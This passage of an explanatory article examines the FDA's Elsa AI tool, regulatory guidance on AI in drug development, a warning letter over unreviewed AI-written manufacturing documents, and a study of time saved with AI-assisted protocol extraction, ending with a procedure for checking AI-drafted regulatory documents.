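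Walsh was right to distinguish between answers from a model's memory and answers from a library. The reader has to find a source before checking the first kind, whereas the second comes with a document to open. But requiring citations ensures only that an answer has a reference. The legal research products linked to real cases and still got the law wrong, and the pages that research agents cited often didn't support the text.

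In July, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one said, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. NBC Palm Springs (2025), citing the same CNN story, reported that Elsa also had no access to many of the documents reviewers needed. Walsh acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa to other language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. Walsh's narrower claim allows for invented studies, which one would expect when a model answers from memory. Misrepresented research is harder to reconcile with that claim, because a model can misread a paper in its input.

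These reports show that errors happened, but not how often. The FDA's announcements give figures for use, not accuracy. In December 2025 the agency reported that more than 70% of staff used Elsa voluntarily. *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, cites the US health secretary's April 2026 statement that over 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools. The firm also considers it unclear to what extent Elsa invents citations or misrepresents findings. The closest thing to a measurement is the FDA's earlier test of Golden Retriever, which answered about 70% of questions fully correctly, but that was a different product with a model from 2023.

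### A new model, and direct access to the data

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Clinical Leader, 2026). The FDA's parent department told employees they could no longer use Claude. A spokesperson confirmed this in Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. NOTUS quotes a banner on an internal FDA website announcing that Google's Gemini would become Elsa's primary model.

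Anything staff had learned about Elsa's typical errors came from using the old model. Models given the same search results can differ widely in how often they err and in what way, so a change of model calls for new testing. The same is true for a sponsor whose supplier replaces the model behind a drafting tool, perhaps without much notice.

Elsa 4.0 followed in May 2026. Until then, staff had to upload documents into each chat. The FDA has merged more than 40 sources of application and submission data into a platform called HALO and has begun connecting it to Elsa.

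This saves work but makes the answers harder to check. A reviewer who uploads three study reports knows what the model received, but if the system chooses from a very large store, the reviewer also has to consider what it failed to find. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told PharmaVoice that Elsa uses retrieval to confine the model to trusted information tailored to each of the agency's centers. That should reduce irrelevant results, but it can't show a reviewer that a relevant report is missing.

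Elsa 4.0 can also search the web through a secure feature and convert scanned pages into text. This creates a risk of outdated web pages and misread digits, which a closed library of clean documents avoids. The FDA says that its experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". That is a very broad promise, and the announcement doesn't say how long the checking takes or how many errors it finds. Officials said at a conference in 2026 that AI doesn't make regulatory decisions at the agency, though Hogan Lovells notes that they wouldn't rule it out in future.

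Walsh and Marty Makary, the commissioner who introduced Elsa, have left the FDA. Fakhouri said in July that it was unclear who was in charge of AI across the agency. The FDA has now named a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*.

### What do regulators require of sponsors?

The FDA's main text on AI for drug companies is *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft guidance from January 2025. It was still not final in mid-2026, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development*. Even a final version would contain recommendations, not legal requirements.

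The draft covers AI that produces information or data to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes AI that a company uses for efficiency, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results, and it gives drafting a submission as an example. Using a model to shorten a paragraph is clearly outside the draft's scope, but a model that copies a dose limit from a study report into a protocol could affect patient safety, so a sponsor would be wise to treat it as covered. The FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure.

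For uses within its scope, the FDA recommends seven steps. The sponsor

1. defines the question that the model will help to answer;
2. defines the model's role, or "context of use";
3. assesses the risk;
4. plans how to show that the output is credible;
5. carries out the plan;
6. documents the results and any departures from the plan;
7. decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

Testing, oversight and documentation should be in proportion to the risk. When a model lists a drug's known side effects for a consent form, the risk is much higher if nobody compares the list with the safety data. A sensible plan would test the system on past trials whose side effects are known, and set the acceptable number of omissions before the test begins.

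Fakhouri, who helped write the draft, now works for Parexel, a company that runs trials for sponsors. In an interview with Brittany Trang of the health news site STAT, she complained that companies were reading the guidance as conservatively as possible, although the FDA had meant it to be flexible.

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also wrote ten principles together, published in January 2026 as the FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*. The principles include human-centric design and a risk-based approach. The agencies offer them as points companies "can consider", so they add no binding duty.

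It is much clearer who is responsible for the text, as the case of Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a US manufacturer, shows. The company used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records, and its quality unit didn't properly review them. On April 2, 2026, the FDA sent it a warning letter, the first with a separate section on the misuse of AI, according to Outsourced Pharma (2026). Purolea had also failed to validate its manufacturing process before distributing its products. It explained that an AI agent had missed the requirement, but the FDA still cited the violation, PharmTech (2026) reports.

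The FDA didn't need a new AI rule for this because its manufacturing rules already required the review and the validation. A lawyer quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) didn't read the letter as a sign that the agency opposes AI. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) advises companies that they remain fully responsible for AI-generated work, including omissions. The case concerned manufacturing, so it doesn't settle how the FDA would treat a faulty protocol. But a trial's sponsor is by definition the party that takes responsibility for it, so blaming the software seems unlikely to work any better there.

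Current rules have become a little harder to find. Under a September 2026 executive order, federal agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The FDA (2026) warns that both terms appear on its pages during the transition, so a keyword search for the old term alone may miss new guidance. Speeches and press statements are no substitute for guidance. PharmaVoice reports that the acting commissioner has confirmed that Makary's informal statements don't represent official policy.

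### Does AI still save time after checking?

Markey and colleagues based their claims of time savings on observations from other projects, but Babaeipour and colleagues measured the time in an experiment. They recruited 13 clinical research coordinators, the people who run trials from day to day at hospitals and clinics. Each coordinator extracted information from two protocols, chosen at random from the 23 in the study. They filled in an empty spreadsheet for one protocol, and for the other they reviewed, completed and corrected a spreadsheet that already contained the AI system's answers. The experiment used the earlier version of the system, built on GPT-4o models.

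The median time fell by 40%, from 150 minutes to 90, and the mean by 28%, from 168 to 121. The abstract's claim that the assisted work was at least 40% faster is therefore true of the median but not the mean. The coordinators timed themselves. Of the 12 who answered a survey, 11 were more satisfied with AI assistance than with manual work, and 10 said they were likely to choose it again.

The next table adds the scores for the AI system's answers before anyone corrected them, which Babaeipour and colleagues report separately. These scores cover nearly all the protocols, while each coordinator score comes from only 5 to 11 tasks.

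| Information | AI alone | AI, then coordinator | Coordinator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | 78% | 94% | 97% |
| General information | 76% | 80% | 74% |
| Adverse events | 78% | 76% | 46% |
| Treatments | 69% | 67% | 56% |
| Visit schedule | 71% | 69% | 66% |
| Site requirements | 46% | 50% | 49% |

Coordinators averaged about 73% with AI and 63% without it. Most of the difference came from adverse events and treatments. Coordinators working without AI often left fields blank when the information was hard to find. They also made copying errors, such as writing "TPI 28" for the drug TPI 287 and dropping a digit from a trial's registration number. Manual work therefore can't be treated as an error-free standard for judging the AI.

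The first two columns are less encouraging. With the same mix of tasks, the AI system's uncorrected answers would average about 70%, so the coordinators' corrections seem to have added only two or three points. In three categories, the corrected answers scored slightly lower than the uncorrected ones. Answers about entry criteria improved a lot, probably because a protocol lists them in a form that is easy to compare with a spreadsheet. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that the coordinators left most of the system's errors uncorrected. People who corrected InformGen's tables improved them much more, but they were checking two structured tables instead of dozens of scattered details.

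The scoring may also have favored the AI. GPT-5 determined the reference answers by comparing one human version with two written by other models, and the results were usually more detailed than a person would write. A coordinator could therefore lose points for a short but adequate answer.

So part of the hour saved may be checking that nobody did, since a coordinator who accepts a wrong answer finishes sooner than one who looks it up. The saving that matters is

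time saved = time to write by hand − (time to check + time to correct)

where the checking is thorough enough to make the two texts equally reliable. No one has measured this for a full protocol with references. As an illustration, suppose it takes four minutes to open a source, find the passage and compare it with the draft. Fifteen references would use up the whole hour, and 80 would take more than five hours. A writer who works by hand also has to read those sources, so the AI may still come out ahead, but by less than a comparison of drafting times would suggest.

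### Why people miss errors

Eleven of the 12 coordinators in the survey said the AI reduced how much they had to think or decide. This makes the work less tiring, but it is a drawback if the remaining work is finding mistakes. Mistakes are hard to spot from a draft's wording, and its references can make it look already checked. The lawyer in *Farris* spent six hours on a draft and still missed three quotations that weren't in the cited sources.

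Walsh argued that errors were unlikely to leave the FDA because several layers of staff review each piece of work. If three reviewers each independently missed 30% of errors, only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) would get through. But their misses may not be independent, because they all read the same plausible sentence and each may assume that someone else has opened the source. If none of them opens it, they will all miss any error that can be found only by checking the source.

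A better model doesn't necessarily leave fewer errors in the final text. Suppose a draft contains 40 errors and a reviewer catches 70% of them, which leaves 12. A new model makes only 20 errors, but the reviewer trusts it more and catches only 40% of them, which also leaves 12.

Babaeipour and colleagues didn't plant known errors in the spreadsheets, so we can't tell from their study what share of errors the coordinators caught. A team can plant errors to test its own reviewers with fairly little effort. It could take a finished, correct document, change some doses, swap a few references for others on the same topic and delete a risk the document is required to list, then count how many of these errors the reviewers find. The reviewers shouldn't know that it is a test, and the team should remove the errors before anyone uses the document.

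### A checking procedure

Hogan Lovells advises sponsors who use AI for FDA documents to keep records of human review, check sources and control versions. The failures described in earlier sections suggest how to do these things and in what order.

A reviewer should check the version of each source first, because comparing a draft with the wrong edition wastes all the later work. For each rule the draft relies on, the reviewer should confirm on the regulator's website that the document is final, in force and unamended. Citing the FDA's draft on AI as a requirement, for example, misstates both its status and how binding it is. This check is needed even with a strong model, since outdated documents misled even GPT-5.5. The reviewer should also check each paper for retractions, and repeat all these checks just before submission.

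The reviewer should then open the source and read the passage along with the text around it, because exceptions often come a sentence or two later. Software can confirm that a link works, but the reviewer has to decide whether the passage says the same thing as the draft and whether it applies to this drug, population and country. If the source sets out several parties' views, the reviewer should also check whose view the passage gives. For any quotation in the draft, the reviewer should search the source for the exact words.

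Reviewers must still check every number and unit, including doses, time limits and patient counts, against the original page, because the extracted text may contain a misread digit. In a table, they should confirm the row and column headings before the value. Ordinary code can check sums and unit conversions, and whether the protocol, consent form and registry entry agree.

To check for omissions, the reviewer should list the elements required by the guidance, and the procedures and risks in the protocol, before reading the draft. Otherwise the draft will shape the reviewer's idea of what belongs in it. Consent forms drafted with ordinary retrieval had such omissions, as did AutoIND's long summaries, and Purolea's missed validation was another. For claims like "no comparable trial used this endpoint", the reviewer should rerun the registry search with broader terms, in case the first query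 was too narrow.

Few teams can check everything with equal care. Entry criteria, doses, risks and reporting deadlines deserve a full check, while a sample may be enough for background statements. Sampling gives weaker assurance than people often expect. If a reviewer checks 50 of 200 references at random and finds no faults, about ten of the other 150 could still be faulty.

Finally, the team should keep a record of what the system retrieved and what people did with it. This should include the model and its version, each query and its date, the number of matches and how many of them the system read, the passages given to the model, and the edition of each document. It should also name the person who checked each section and show what they changed. The number of matches can reveal that a tool cut the list short. The record also lets the team trace errors. If a dose is wrong, the saved passage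 shows whether the source was wrong, the parser misread it or the model changed it. The team can then check its other documents for the same fault.
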